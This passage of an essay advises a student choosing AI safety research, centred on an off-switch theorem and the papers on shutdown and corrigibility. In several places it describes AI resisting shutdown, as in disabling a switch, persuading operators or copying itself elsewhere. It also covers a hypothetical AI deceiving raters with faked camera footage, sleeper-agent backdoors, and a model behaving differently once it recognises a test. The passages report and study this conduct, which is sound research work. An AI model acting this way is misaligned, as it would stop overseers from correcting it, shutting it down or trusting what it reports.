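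Soares and colleagues listed that last property among their requirements: an agent should create only successors that also obey shutdown commands. Their problem statement therefore extends beyond a single agent to the systems it builds, but not to a rival company's systems. It represents the programmers only by the probability that they press the button, so the theorems hold whatever the programmers' reasons are but can't help explain who would press it. The work carries over least well to learned systems. Utility indifference adds a term to a utility function that somebody writes down. Developers can add a similar term to the reward used in training, but the trained network may not pursue that reward. Soares and his co-authors expected to need a very different framework eventually and described the shutdown problem as a toy model.

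*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the human as a player who has reasons for switching a robot off or leaving it on. The robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. It tries to maximise the human's utility but doesn't know exactly what that is. If the human chooses well, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because the human will block only harmful plans.

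Suppose the robot thinks its plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting for a human who never makes mistakes is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e,

which is better than acting only if e is less than 0.4. In this example, the robot defers as long as the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot's plan is to be harmful. A robot that is 95% sure of its plan will accept an error rate of only 5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler a big red off switch.

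In this game, "the operator" means one person who judges fairly well and whose interests the robot serves. The robot's reason to defer doesn't depend on whether that person is decent, so it will also defer to someone from the small group with harmful plans. The paper suggests that at the extreme the human could stand for the whole human race and the robot for all AI systems. Humanity would then need something like a single utility function, which rival developers don't share. The paper leaves the case of a second human to future work.

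One result from the game is still useful in a world with many developers. Uncertainty makes the robot defer, but a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies is less valuable, and it loses more value when it has more plans to choose from. A company in a close race would therefore have a reason to build a more confident robot.

Later work has made the human and the robot more realistic, mostly without adding more people. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot estimates the human's preferences by machine learning. The main finding is similar to that of earlier work: if the human is imperfectly rational, the robot has to be uncertain in order to leave its switch alone. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) includes instructions to shut down in a game of the same kind. It assumes a single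 utility model, which it describes as typical of work on AI shutdown. A student who learns the problem from these papers could easily take that assumption to be part of the notation.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley weakens the assumption about utility. In his 2024 paper on the shutdown problem, which Thorstad sets out in detail, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. Thornley proves that if the agent prefers what it expects after no press to what it expects after a press, it will reliably try to prevent the press, and that if it has the opposite preference, it will try to cause one. The proof places conditions on the agent's preferences. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The proof doesn't require anyone to have written a utility function, so the theorem could apply to a trained network whose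 preferences are consistent enough.

The weaker assumption also leaves room for a possible solution. A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, but Thornley's conditions allow an agent to have no preference between some outcomes. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between futures in which they run for the same length of time, so that they have no reason to give anything up for a longer run. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave roughly like this in small grid worlds where the agents collect coins. Thorstad objects that such an agent will choose randomly between a short run and a long one even if it could collect far more coins in the long one. Competing developers might not accept that loss.

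He also thinks the theorem leaves out an important factor, the request itself. When he tells his dog to drop something disgusting, the dog drops it, although it would rather eat it. An agent that hears an urgent request to stop can learn that carrying on may be disastrous, and an agent that cares about human wishes may mind disobeying. Thornley's conditions exclude this second reaction, because his agent cares only about the consequences of its actions and not about whether it tampered with the button. The theorem is still correct, but its relevance to a trained system depends on how much that system cares about what people ask of it.

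### What other checks find

Changing the threat model tests a question rather than a proposed answer, which can fail even under the original threat model. The method Christiano described in 2021 is better suited to testing answers. He proposes a way to train an AI, then looks for any plausible story in which the resulting AI deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one, he changes or abandons the proposal. He also rejects proposals that would make the AI uncompetitive.

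In one of Christiano's examples, an AI predicts what cameras would record if it carried out a plan, and people rate the predicted videos. If the AI understands the world better than its raters do, it could choose a plan that secretly gathers resources and uses them to show the cameras convincing fake scenes, which people would rate more highly than anything real. Christiano thinks something like this is fairly likely to happen eventually, though far from certain. But he counts even an unlikely failure story against a proposal if it is consistent with everything he knows, and he adds detail to check that it is. He discarded one story because it relied on an AI doing something impossible, simulating the physics of its surroundings down to the atoms, including the computer it was running on. A more plausible version revealed the same problem.

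Applying this method to the student's theorem quickly produces a failure. A developer measures u and s before release, makes the switch hard enough to disable, and releases the agent. A month later, an unforeseen opportunity raises u sharply, and the switch is no longer protected. Soares and colleagues noticed the same danger when they considered an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery. None of the five changes in the student's record would have exposed this failure, because the developer, the operators and the type of agent all stay the same.

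Christiano's method is also meant to work for researchers who don't know what AI will look like or how quickly it will improve, since they consider a wide range of failures. But the failures are all of one kind, and a story in which the AI works perfectly for a dictator doesn't count against a proposal. The student therefore can't use the method to find out that the problem has changed under misuse.

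Shimi (2022), in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, looks for assumptions that researchers bring from ordinary science and engineering. There are six on the list:

- the problem has limits that researchers can estimate;
- they can experiment on the thing itself;
- they can safely try again after a failure;
- the future will resemble an average over what could happen now;
- they can study the problem in isolation;
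- the system responds to interventions in a simple, predictable way.

Examining the assumption about isolation is especially useful here. The student's agent can only leave the switch alone or disable it. A real agent might persuade the operators not to press it or start a copy of itself on another computer. So c should stand for the lowest cost of any form of resistance, including forms the student hasn't thought of. Restating the question for ten developers or a trained network doesn't reveal this, because the list of options stays the same.

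Shimi's reasons for doubting the six assumptions mostly come from one threat model, in which a very powerful system changes the world before anyone can interrupt it. Under a different threat model, where progress is slow and early failures are small, trying again may be safe for a while. Shimi insists only that readers debate the assumptions, not that they reject them. A student could combine the two methods by revisiting the six assumptions after each change to the threat model.

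### An agenda sorted by scenario

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, applies a similar idea to a whole field. It sorts about 400 research questions mainly by four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI:

- countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development and eventually use them;
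- the United States races to develop advanced AI and control it worldwide;
- private companies carry on with little regulation;
- countries slow each other down by threatening sabotage.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), which three people at MIRI helped write, the off switch was a button on one agent. Ten years later, MIRI uses the term "Off Switch" for laws, inspections and controls on computer chips that could halt AI development everywhere. This is close to the student's question as restated for many developers, where the main difficulty is giving people a reason to use the switch.

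Some of the agenda's questions apply to only one scenario. For example, the question of which computing hardware governments would need to monitor after a halt begins hardly matters if nobody agrees to halt. Other questions recur in a slightly different form. The team asks how to reduce racing between nations in the American project scenario, and between firms in the scenario with lightly regulated companies. A few questions, such as how the cost of running AI models is changing, appear under a separate heading because they are useful in many scenarios.

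The same question can have a different answer in each scenario. If private companies lead, the team wants them to protect their models and methods from theft as well as they can. Under the threat of sabotage, security has to keep out terrorists but remain weak enough for rival countries to see each other's progress and interfere. A researcher who worked on "how to secure AI laboratories" without naming a scenario might develop security that makes sabotage harder and the balance between countries less stable.

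The four scenarios vary much less in other respects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* considers misuse, war and permanent authoritarian rule as well as loss of control, but it treats loss of control as the default outcome if superhuman AI arrives soon. It argues that even people who doubt this have reasons to want an Off Switch, because it would also help against terrorism and conflict between countries. But its main reason for favouring an eventual halt is the danger of loss of control. Sorting by scenario therefore tests assumptions about governments more thoroughly than assumptions about AI.

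### Does a robust problem become too vague?

A student who tries to make a research question fit every threat model may end up asking "how can people keep AI from doing harm?" That question makes sense under all of them, but nobody can prove a theorem about it or tell when they have finished answering it. The original question had an answer partly because it was narrow.

Some generalisations avoid this problem. The student earlier replaced c ≥ p(u − s) with c ≥ u − s, which covers every possible value of p and is just as exact. The original off-switch paper assumed a bell curve for the robot's beliefs in some of its results, and a particular formula for the human's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. Christiano's search for a method that works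 in the worst plausible case is also demanding without being vague in principle, although he admits that "plausible" is hard to define. Each of these problems still names the thing it makes assumptions about and requires an answer for more versions of it, whereas a problem becomes vague when it no longer names that thing.

When no such generalisation is available, it is better to state the scope than to widen the problem. Thorstad does this with the shutdown problem. Thornley's version requires an agent to shut down when someone presses a button, to avoid preventing or causing the press, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently. Thorstad replaces the button with a request and limits the problem to stated circumstances, in his case those in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He also drops the rule against causing shutdown, since an agent about to cause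 a catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it. His version covers fewer situations, but it is easier to tell which evidence is relevant. For example, a model that ignores a request to stop during a maths exercise is no longer a clear example of the problem.

The student's plan already excluded groups of agents and operators who don't want to press the switch. After restating the question, the student can be more exact:

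> This project concerns one agent with consistent preferences, whose operators want to be able to switch it off. It doesn't address who should control the switch, or why a company would use it while its rivals carry on. The result will be useful in those cases only if a regulator or an agreement between companies settles both matters.

Every researcher might state a narrow scope and leave the hardest part to someone else. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* suggests that beginners practise by inventing and then breaking complete proposals for safe AI, because people who work only on components won't learn to notice "shell games", in which a difficulty seems to vanish from one part of a proposal because it has moved to another. It also warns against questioning whichever assumption is easiest to attack, such as what "alignment" means, as a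 way to avoid learning from people who have studied the problem. The student can guard against a shell game by sketching a complete proposal around the theorem, including who sets the rules, who presses the switch and who checks for copies. If nobody can suggest how one of those parts would work, that part may be a better research question than the theorem.

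## How much of this should be done before the research starts?

The student could easily spend months on theories of change, useless worlds and restated problems before proving anything. Researchers who publish advice on choosing projects disagree about how much of this to do first. Some want newcomers to form their own view of the risk before they pick a question, while others want them to run an experiment the same day.

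### Forming a view of the risk first

In *The Shortest Path Between Scylla and Charybdis*, Ruthenis tells researchers to start by building their own model of the problem: what the threat is, what people know about neural networks and agents, and how that bears on the threat. He then tells them to go through the existing approaches, work out how each is supposed to help and which model of AI risk it assumes, and decide whether they agree with that model. He expects this to eliminate a few approaches as obvious nonsense and leave several that seem convincing.

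To choose among those, Ruthenis looks for one that is neither too concrete nor too abstract. Research is too concrete if its findings won't carry over to AGI in time, which might be true of listing what every neuron does in one particular language model. It is too abstract if its findings won't connect with practice in time. Where a topic falls depends on the researcher's threat model, as it did for his own agenda. Ruthenis is wary of choosing by personal fit, because someone who picks an irrelevant topic that suits their skills has, as he puts it, multiplied their impact by zero. A theory student who enjoys proving things about agents has reason to heed this warning.

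*Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* accepts that newcomers already defer to other people on many important questions and have to. Its main concern is deference on background questions, because these determine what a person goes on to investigate. People often leave such questions unexamined for years, and by then they have built a career on the answers. The post recommends examining key questions "early and often", since a wrong assumption closes off a whole area of research for as long as it lasts. But it doesn't expect anyone to finish examining them before starting research. It describes learning to think about alignment as a continuing process and recommends keeping answers to the broadest questions provisional.

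The post acknowledges that it gives no evidence for its advice. It also starts from the strong assumption that alignment is probably harder than anything humanity has done and that nobody is close to knowing how to solve it. If that is true, a newcomer who joins an existing line of experiments without questioning it will probably waste their effort.

### Running an experiment first

Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, gives nearly the opposite advice in *How I select alignment research projects*. He describes two ways of choosing a project. He can start with a problem and look for an approach, or he can pursue a technique that seems to work and figure out, in parallel or afterwards, what it might be useful for. He does both, but he thinks alignment researchers underrate the second. When an interviewer asked when he thinks about the theory of change, he said that for some projects he does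 so along the way.

His main reason is that a first experiment may take only a couple of hours or a few messages to a model, so he loses little if the direction turns out to be unimportant. For example, he knew that other researchers cared about whether models can tell when someone is testing them. He tried some questions on a model instead of spending half a day reading about the topic, and got an interesting result. Such a result also gives colleagues something definite to discuss, which helps because the value of this kind of test depends on details that are hard to judge in the abstract.

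A theory of change written in advance can also go out of date quickly. As an intern at DeepMind, Perez set out to collect hard questions that nobody knew the answers to, so that researchers could test methods for supervising very capable models. The search queries he looked through were disappointingly factual. Then a colleague suggested generating the questions with a language model. The project changed direction within a week and eventually became a paper on using language models to find weaknesses in other language models.

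But Perez still does some thinking first. He often writes two pages on the problem, the motivation, a possible solution and the experiments, and sends them to people whose views on AI safety he respects. The most relevant comment at that stage is often that the project wouldn't matter much even if it were extremely successful. This is the useless-world test, carried out by someone with no stake in the project. He would also think more before starting on a new direction. And he expects a purely experimental approach to work less well for junior researchers unless a mentor gives them a good direction.

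Perez also relies on other people's threat models. He says he doesn't have particularly strong intuitions about alignment but knows broadly which areas people consider relevant, and that being at Anthropic draws him towards interesting problems. This saves a lot of time if his colleagues are right, but it is also the kind of deference on background questions that *Abstract advice* warns about. One commenter on the interview called his method a recipe for mediocre projects, because someone else would probably have done something similar anyway.

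Perez replied that people who don't like his research should ignore his advice. He thinks some existing agendas are promising but too few people are carrying them out, so a researcher who works quickly and well could double the amount of good work on one. He agrees that his approach is wrong if the existing agendas aren't promising. He guesses that part of the dispute is about whether alignment research lacks ideas or execution.

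How much to do beforehand depends on the threat model. Researchers who expect dangerous systems to resemble today's language models have reason to think that current experiments mainly need more people. Those who expect a different kind of system, or think nobody has posed the problem properly yet, will see little value in doing the same experiments faster. A researcher who goes straight to experiments is therefore relying on a threat model, even if they haven't stated it.

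### A believable story, then a quick test

Sherburn's list of heuristics, which Orpheus16 and danesherbs published, comes between these positions. It starts with a believable story in which the project reduces the risk, ahead of mentorship, resources and enthusiasm. Several later items are about speed. Sherburn considers whether he will get feedback in the first day or week, whether using an already trained model would let him run experiments 10 to 100 times faster, and how easily he could leave the project.

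A rough story is enough for a project that gives quick feedback and is easy to abandon. The student needs a better one before starting on the switch-off theorem, because it may take months to find out whether the proof works, and abandoning it halfway would leave little of value.

Newcomers to AI safety also hear that conceptual research is useless until it ends in code or a theorem, with threat modelling as the main exception. The student's project meets this standard. But mathematics can hide the fact that there is no good reason to expect a line of research to succeed, so the student should be able to explain without the mathematics why the project could succeed.

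Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind works on mechanistic interpretability, changed his emphasis during 2025. In April, he divided research into choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses and communicating the results (*How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda, 2025). He called the choice of problem crucial but said it can be quick for someone with a mentor, and advised people to rely on one for their first project or two. He thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they believe they should already have a hypothesis when they are still exploring. He includes knowing which problems matter in what he calls "research taste". A newcomer who relies on a mentor's taste will usually adopt the mentor's threat model too.

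By December, Nanda was putting the theory of change first. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he said his team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. For the first half of the year, the team tried to improve a score for how well the technique reconstructed that activity, and he doesn't think he learned much. The team learned more once it tried to use sparse autoencoders on tasks. They were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simpler methods beat them when researchers already knew what they were looking for. He said an objective task helps show whether an insight is true, but the task also has to be connected to a goal that matters, because a true insight isn't necessarily useful.

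Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives an example. The team wants developers to be able to find out how well aligned future models are. From this it derives a narrower goal of stopping models from acting differently during tests. It then chooses a task it can attempt today, such as trying to stop a current model from behaving differently when it recognises a test. The team also allows projects driven by curiosity. These begin in a setting that seems likely to be useful, and after about two weeks the researchers look for a task that would confirm their findings. If they can't find one, they move on.

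The team also states the beliefs its method depends on. It wants its work to pay off within about ten years, partly because it takes seriously the possibility that AGI will arrive in two to five. It would still want quick feedback if AGI were 20 years away, but it says readers who are confident of very long timelines won't share some of its urgency. Those readers can therefore tell which parts of the advice to discount.

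Critics object that nobody could have written a theory of change for the most important discoveries. Newton couldn't have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he invented it, and a ten-year limit might have discouraged him. Defenders answer that most progress comes from smaller steps. If alignment requires a discovery on Newton's scale, insisting on a theory of change could deter the people most likely to make it.

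### Do research tools need a threat model?

Some people think that certain useful work doesn't depend on beliefs about the risk, and they usually cite building tools for other researchers. A programmer who makes experiments easier to run may not need to think that AI is dangerous. Perez mentions an OpenAI service that let his collaborators train a model further with a single function call. Such a service is equally useful for studying deception and misuse.

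Nanda made a related argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that predicting the future is hard and that the argument he found most convincing was that people are probably safer if they understand a potentially dangerous thing than if they don't.

Tools still depend on assumptions, especially about how developers build AI. In a companion piece on research areas, Google DeepMind observes that most interpretability methods implicitly deal with a single pass through the network and don't carry over to models that reason at length before they answer. The team also thinks it likely that developers will eventually build models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words, which would break the tools people now use to read a model's reasoning. Even without such a change, Perez found that the most helpful kind of infrastructure changed about every six months, so a tool that takes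 a year to build could be obsolete by the time it's finished.

The effect of a tool also depends on who uses it. Perez wanted a reliable, efficient program for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which would help safety researchers but also companies that want more capable products. Whether such a tool reduces the risk depends on which group gains more and on whether faster progress is dangerous. Someone has to answer that question, though it doesn't have to be the programmer.

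Suppose the student stops working on the theorem and builds a program that sends shutdown requests to agents and records whether they stop. This approach doesn't require assuming a fixed utility function or a fast takeoff, but it still relies on agents receiving requests as text, agents behaving the same way outside tests, and someone acting on a bad result. If people lose influence gradually while every agent obeys shutdown requests, the results will show no problem.

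For work that could help in several ways, Google DeepMind wants at least one somewhat plausible theory of change, but doesn't require confidence in any single one. The student could check for one by asking two researchers with different threat models what they would do differently if they had the program.

### What eight hours of checking can save

A ten-week project at 40 hours a week takes 400 hours, and MATS estimated that its plan would take up to eight. Let h be the hours spent checking assumptions and N the hours in the project. Let q be the probability that the check leads to a better project, and f the fraction of the project's value that this saves. If value is measured in hours of useful work, checking breaks even when

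q × f × N = h, so q = h/(fN).

If the check replaces a worthless project with a good one, f is 1 and the break-even probability is 8/400 = 2%. If it saves only a tenth of the value, the break-even probability is 8/(0.1 × 400) = 20%.

The check helps only if the project has a serious flaw, the check reveals it, and the student changes the plan. If these have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, then q is 0.06. With f equal to 1, the check saves 24 hours on average, three times as long as it takes. But if a mentor has assigned the topic and won't change it, the last probability is close to zero and so is the value of the check. If the student waits until halfway through the project, only 200 hours are left to save, so the 2% becomes 4%.

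Longer checks are much harder to justify:

| Time spent checking | Break-even probability if the check saves the whole value | Break-even probability if it saves a tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 hours | 2% | 20% |
| One week (40 hours) | 10% | 100% |
| One month (160 hours) | 40% | Can't break even |
| Three months (480 hours) | Can't break even | Can't break even |

Perez has seen many junior researchers spend a month reading about alignment, and he says criticism of every direction can make them feel they need up to three months to decide what to do, which is longer than the whole project. But the model of AI risk that Ruthenis recommends would also inform later projects. If a month spent building one informs five 400-hour projects, the break-even probability falls from 40% to 160/2,000 = 8%. Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly spreads this work across projects. Every so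 often it identifies promising areas and then looks for projects within them, rather than reasoning from first principles for every project.

A check can also do harm by ending a good project. If there is a 5% chance of this, and the replacement is worth half as much, the average loss is 0.05 × 0.5 × 400 = 10 hours, on top of the eight hours spent on the check. The check then has to save 18 hours on average to be worthwhile, which raises the break-even figure from 2% to 4.5%.

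### Which step should come first?

*Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* advises doing whatever is most informative per unit of time, which helps explain why Ruthenis and Perez recommend different orders. Suppose an experiment takes eight hours and has a 50% chance of showing that an idea doesn't work, while checking assumptions also takes eight hours and has a 10% chance of ending the project. Doing the experiment first takes 8 + 0.5 × 8 = 12 hours on average, and checking the assumptions first takes 8 + 0.9 × 8 = 15.2 hours.

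Now suppose the student needs 200 hours for a serious attempt at the proof, with a 20% chance of finding that it can't work. Starting with the proof takes an average of 206.4 hours (200 + 0.8 × 8), and checking first takes 188 (8 + 0.9 × 200). With these numbers, Perez's order is better for a one-day experiment and Ruthenis's is better for a theorem.

Jacob Steinhardt, who proposed the rule, reports that he made little progress for over a year before adopting it and then completed a project every four months on average. He adds that other changes contributed, so his experience is only weak evidence for the method.

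### When no experiment would expose the mistake

In empirical work, a wrong premise often soon causes trouble because a method fails or a result differs from the researcher's prediction. This doesn't happen with a proof, so the student could extend the theorem for years without learning from the mathematics that no real agent fits it.

Perez makes an exception for conceptual work for this reason. Researchers who deliberately train a flaw into a model to study it must first decide which flaw is worth demonstrating, and he says they can run almost no experiments to find out. His colleague Evan Hubinger once spent a week thinking about this question, which partly led to their work on "sleeper agents". In that work, they found that standard safety training sometimes fails to remove hidden behaviour from a model.

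Experiments can also miss a wrong premise, even when they give fast, precise feedback. Google DeepMind describes how Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers partly suppressed this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%.

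The student should therefore consider each load-bearing assumption separately, whatever kind of project it belongs to. The planned experiment on existing agents could provide evidence against the assumption of a fixed utility function, so the student can leave much of that question until then. Neither the experiment nor the proof could show that operators won't want to press the switch, or that rival agents will carry on. The student should spend most of the eight hours on assumptions like these, which the research can't test.

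### Can criticism come too early?

A new idea is often vague or mistaken at first, and critics can only judge the version they see. An objection that refutes the student's first formula might not apply to a better one. Perez worries that a newcomer who reads a great critique of an idea will conclude that the idea may not be worth working on. Even *Abstract advice*, which tells researchers to doubt their ideas until they understand why they can't work, adds that this doesn't mean they should "smush" their butterfly ideas, meaning those still too fragile for harsh criticism.

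When nearly every research direction has attracted a forceful critique, the existence of one is only weak evidence against a particular direction. Suppose 30% of directions are good, and that 90% of the good ones and 95% of the bad ones have attracted a forceful critique. Learning that a direction has attracted one lowers the probability that it is good from 30% to about 29%. The content of the critique is more informative, especially if it identifies an assumption that the project can't do without.

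Waiting too long is also risky, because researchers become attached to their ideas. *Abstract advice* warns them to notice when they secretly hope an idea is good because it would bring collaborators, recognition or funding. Its exercise of inventing and breaking proposals also helps, because each new idea builds on concepts that survived the last round of criticism.

A short period without criticism avoids both problems, provided it has a fixed end. The student could spend a few days working out the toy version of the theorem without defending its importance, then give it to critics before starting on the full proof. The critics would have a definite claim to examine, c ≥ u − s, and its assumptions. If the critics were right, the student would have lost only a few days.

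## When should a written assumption be revised?

Critics of theories of change complain that people tend to neglect them after writing them, especially if the document shows a route to impact without a timetable. The same could happen to the student's plan. It gives a probability of about 50% that trained agents behave like maximisers of a fixed utility function, and unless someone has a reason to reopen the document, it will still give 50% in two years.

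RAND, an American research institute, traces many unwelcome surprises in organisations to assumptions that their leaders had "forgotten" they were making. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) describes a method for dealing with this problem.

### Assumption-based planning

RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army, which was planning up to 30 years ahead as the Cold War ended. The Army had been projecting a likely future from current trends, but those trends were no longer a good guide. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) instead start with an existing plan and look for what could make it fail.

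Planners begin by listing the plan's assumptions and keeping the important ones, which *Assumption-based planning* (Dewar, 2002) calls "load-bearing". "Our long-range weapons will be militarily effective" qualified, but "The Army will fight combined with the forces of other nations" didn't, because the plan would stay the same if the Army fought alone. The RAND team found 23 assumptions in the Army's plan, eight of them unstated. Among the examples the team published, only the unstated ones were arguably important.

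Dewar and colleagues find unstated assumptions by looking for choices. An army that decides to stress offensive operations must expect attacking to work better than defending. Wanting high-quality soldiers reveals very little, since every army wants them. The student's most revealing choice is to write a proof instead of running experiments.

The next step is to find which load-bearing assumptions are also vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could make them fail before the end of the planning period. The period needs an end date because any assumption could fail given unlimited time. To stop experts from simply extending current trends, RAND asked them to imagine waking up after 30 years asleep and to guess what the Army now did. Each expert could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world, and these questions showed which changes the experts thought were possible and relevant.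 A student whose proof will take two years could ask colleagues to imagine waking up in October 2028. If several ask whether anyone can still switch off one agent without switching off thousands, the student has found a vulnerable assumption.

The planners then choose *signposts*, events that would show that an assumption is failing. In Dewar's example, a morning forecast of evening rain is a signpost for an outdoor dinner. Most signposts are less clear. One of the Army's assumptions was that the United States would remain the main force for keeping order in the world. If the United Nations stepped into a conflict instead, that would be some evidence against it, but Dewar and colleagues thought that even three interventions in the next four conflicts would be ambiguous. They recommend counting the instances for and against, and using judgment to decide how many are enough.

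The last two steps are a *shaping action*, which tries to control whether the assumption fails, and a *hedging action*, which prepares for its failure. The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell considered building a very expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic, on the assumption that gas prices would stay high. Western European countries had informally agreed to limit the Soviet share of their market to 35%. Shell's planners described a future in which the Soviet Union reformed and the limit ended, and they identified politicians who might lead such a reform, including Mikhail Gorbachev. As hedges, Shell worked to make the platform cheaper and avoided buying other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices later collapsed, it could buy reserves at half their price six months earlier. This is one success, retold from a book on strategy, so it is better evidence of how the steps fit together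 than of how often they work.

Because planners can't take every possible action at once, Dewar and colleagues ask how soon the assumption could fail, whether there would be a warning, and how long the action would take. If a warning would leave enough time to act, planners can wait for it. Without a warning, they can still wait if the action would be quick enough to help after the failure. Any other action is a candidate to take now, except for very disruptive hedges, which may need clear evidence of failure first.

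### A record for the switch-off question

Suppose the student starts the two-year proof in October 2026 and writes the following record on the first day. The thresholds and dates are illustrative.

| Assumption | Signpost | Next review | What changes if it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers get no second attempt | A developer catches an agent disabling its switch, retrains it, and the fix still works in the next two generations | October 2027 | Replace the proof with a test that developers can repeat |
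| The proof will be ready before developers settle the design | Measurements at two developers show capabilities growing at least 1.5 times as fast as before | January 2027 | Publish a weaker theorem within three months |
| One developer is far ahead | Three reviews in a row find a different developer in the lead | January 2027 | Ask who would switch off first |
| There is one agent to switch off | Copies of an agent carry on its task after operators stop it | January 2027 | Restate the theorem for a group |
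| Trained agents roughly maximise a fixed utility function | The penalty for disabling the switch makes no difference in the experiment, or in a repeat with new tasks | March 2027 | Stop the proof |
| Operators want to press the switch and can | None of the five people who approve releases would accept any delay | January 2027 | Look for a regulator who would require the guarantee |

Faster progress affects the first two rows in opposite ways. It makes a second attempt less likely, which makes the theorem more valuable, but it also makes the theorem more likely to come too late. A student who had written only "fast takeoff" would have missed this. The record also splits "a single agent" into two assumptions, because one developer could be far ahead while running thousands of agents.

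The student can use RAND's questions to decide what to do now. Finding a regulator to talk to might take a week, so that can wait until after the interviews. The weaker theorem would take three months, so the student should start on it now if developers might settle their designs with only a month's warning. Sending developers an early draft would be a shaping action, since it could persuade them to leave room for the result.

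### Evidence on speed

The most careful recent analysis of whether AI research is about to feed on itself comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when progress in AI would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. This requires a loop in which better AI makes research more productive, research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make better AI. The loop sustains itself if

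(return to research) × (research gained from better AI) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They set the return to research at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been roughly tripling each year. The last factor is about 6.5 on their scale, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. The middle factor therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

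Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure by comparing two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which are 16 points apart. Anthropic's engineers said AI made them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%, since 1.09 to the 16th power is roughly 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but even that figure implies a gain of less than 15% per point. They also think the gain per point is rising, so a self-sustaining acceleration could still begin soon.

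The calculation depends heavily on engineers' self-reports. METR, the nonprofit where Cunningham works, studies the risks of advanced AI and has criticised such evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports and found that the staff survey in it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. In a July note on the economics paper, METR (2026) described the calibration as "very loose" and said that a long, rapid acceleration couldn't be ruled out.

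Counting output avoids some of the problems with surveys, but the quality of the output may change. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), also at METR, calculated from this that researchers were more than twice as productive, if the new code was as good and concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

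Newer evidence arrived in November, after METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. People still directed the research. METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks, but thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of them, so outsiders can't check it.

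This finding doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues, because METR measured how fast progress was while staff and computing power were still growing, and their paper is about whether progress would keep accelerating without that growth. Anthropic's staff also told METR that they were about 12 times as productive with the best internal model as without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. A 15% gain per point compounds to about double over five points, so this increase would meet the paper's threshold if the newer model scored no more than five points above Mythos 5. But these answers came from informal polls and interviews, which have the same weakness as the earlier surveys.

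OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. The rate varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code to run finished models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Staff who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, one of them credited OpenAI's coding agent with key insights.

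These findings are reasonably good evidence that progress has sped up at Anthropic, and weaker evidence that it has sped up at other developers. They matter most for the second row of the record. If progress everywhere ran at 1.9 times its old rate, the two years spent on the proof would bring as much progress as 3.8 years at the old rate. When the student offered the theorem to developers in October 2028, their agents would be as capable as the old trend would have predicted for the summer of 2030.

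Even so, the signpost requires measurements at two developers. Anthropic's earlier estimates of 1.5 and 1.7 don't count as the second, because they come from the same company and probably the same index. OpenAI's success rates come from another company but don't measure how fast capabilities are growing. The student should assign a higher probability to the proof being late and start on the weaker theorem, which is useful either way, but shouldn't drop the full proof yet.

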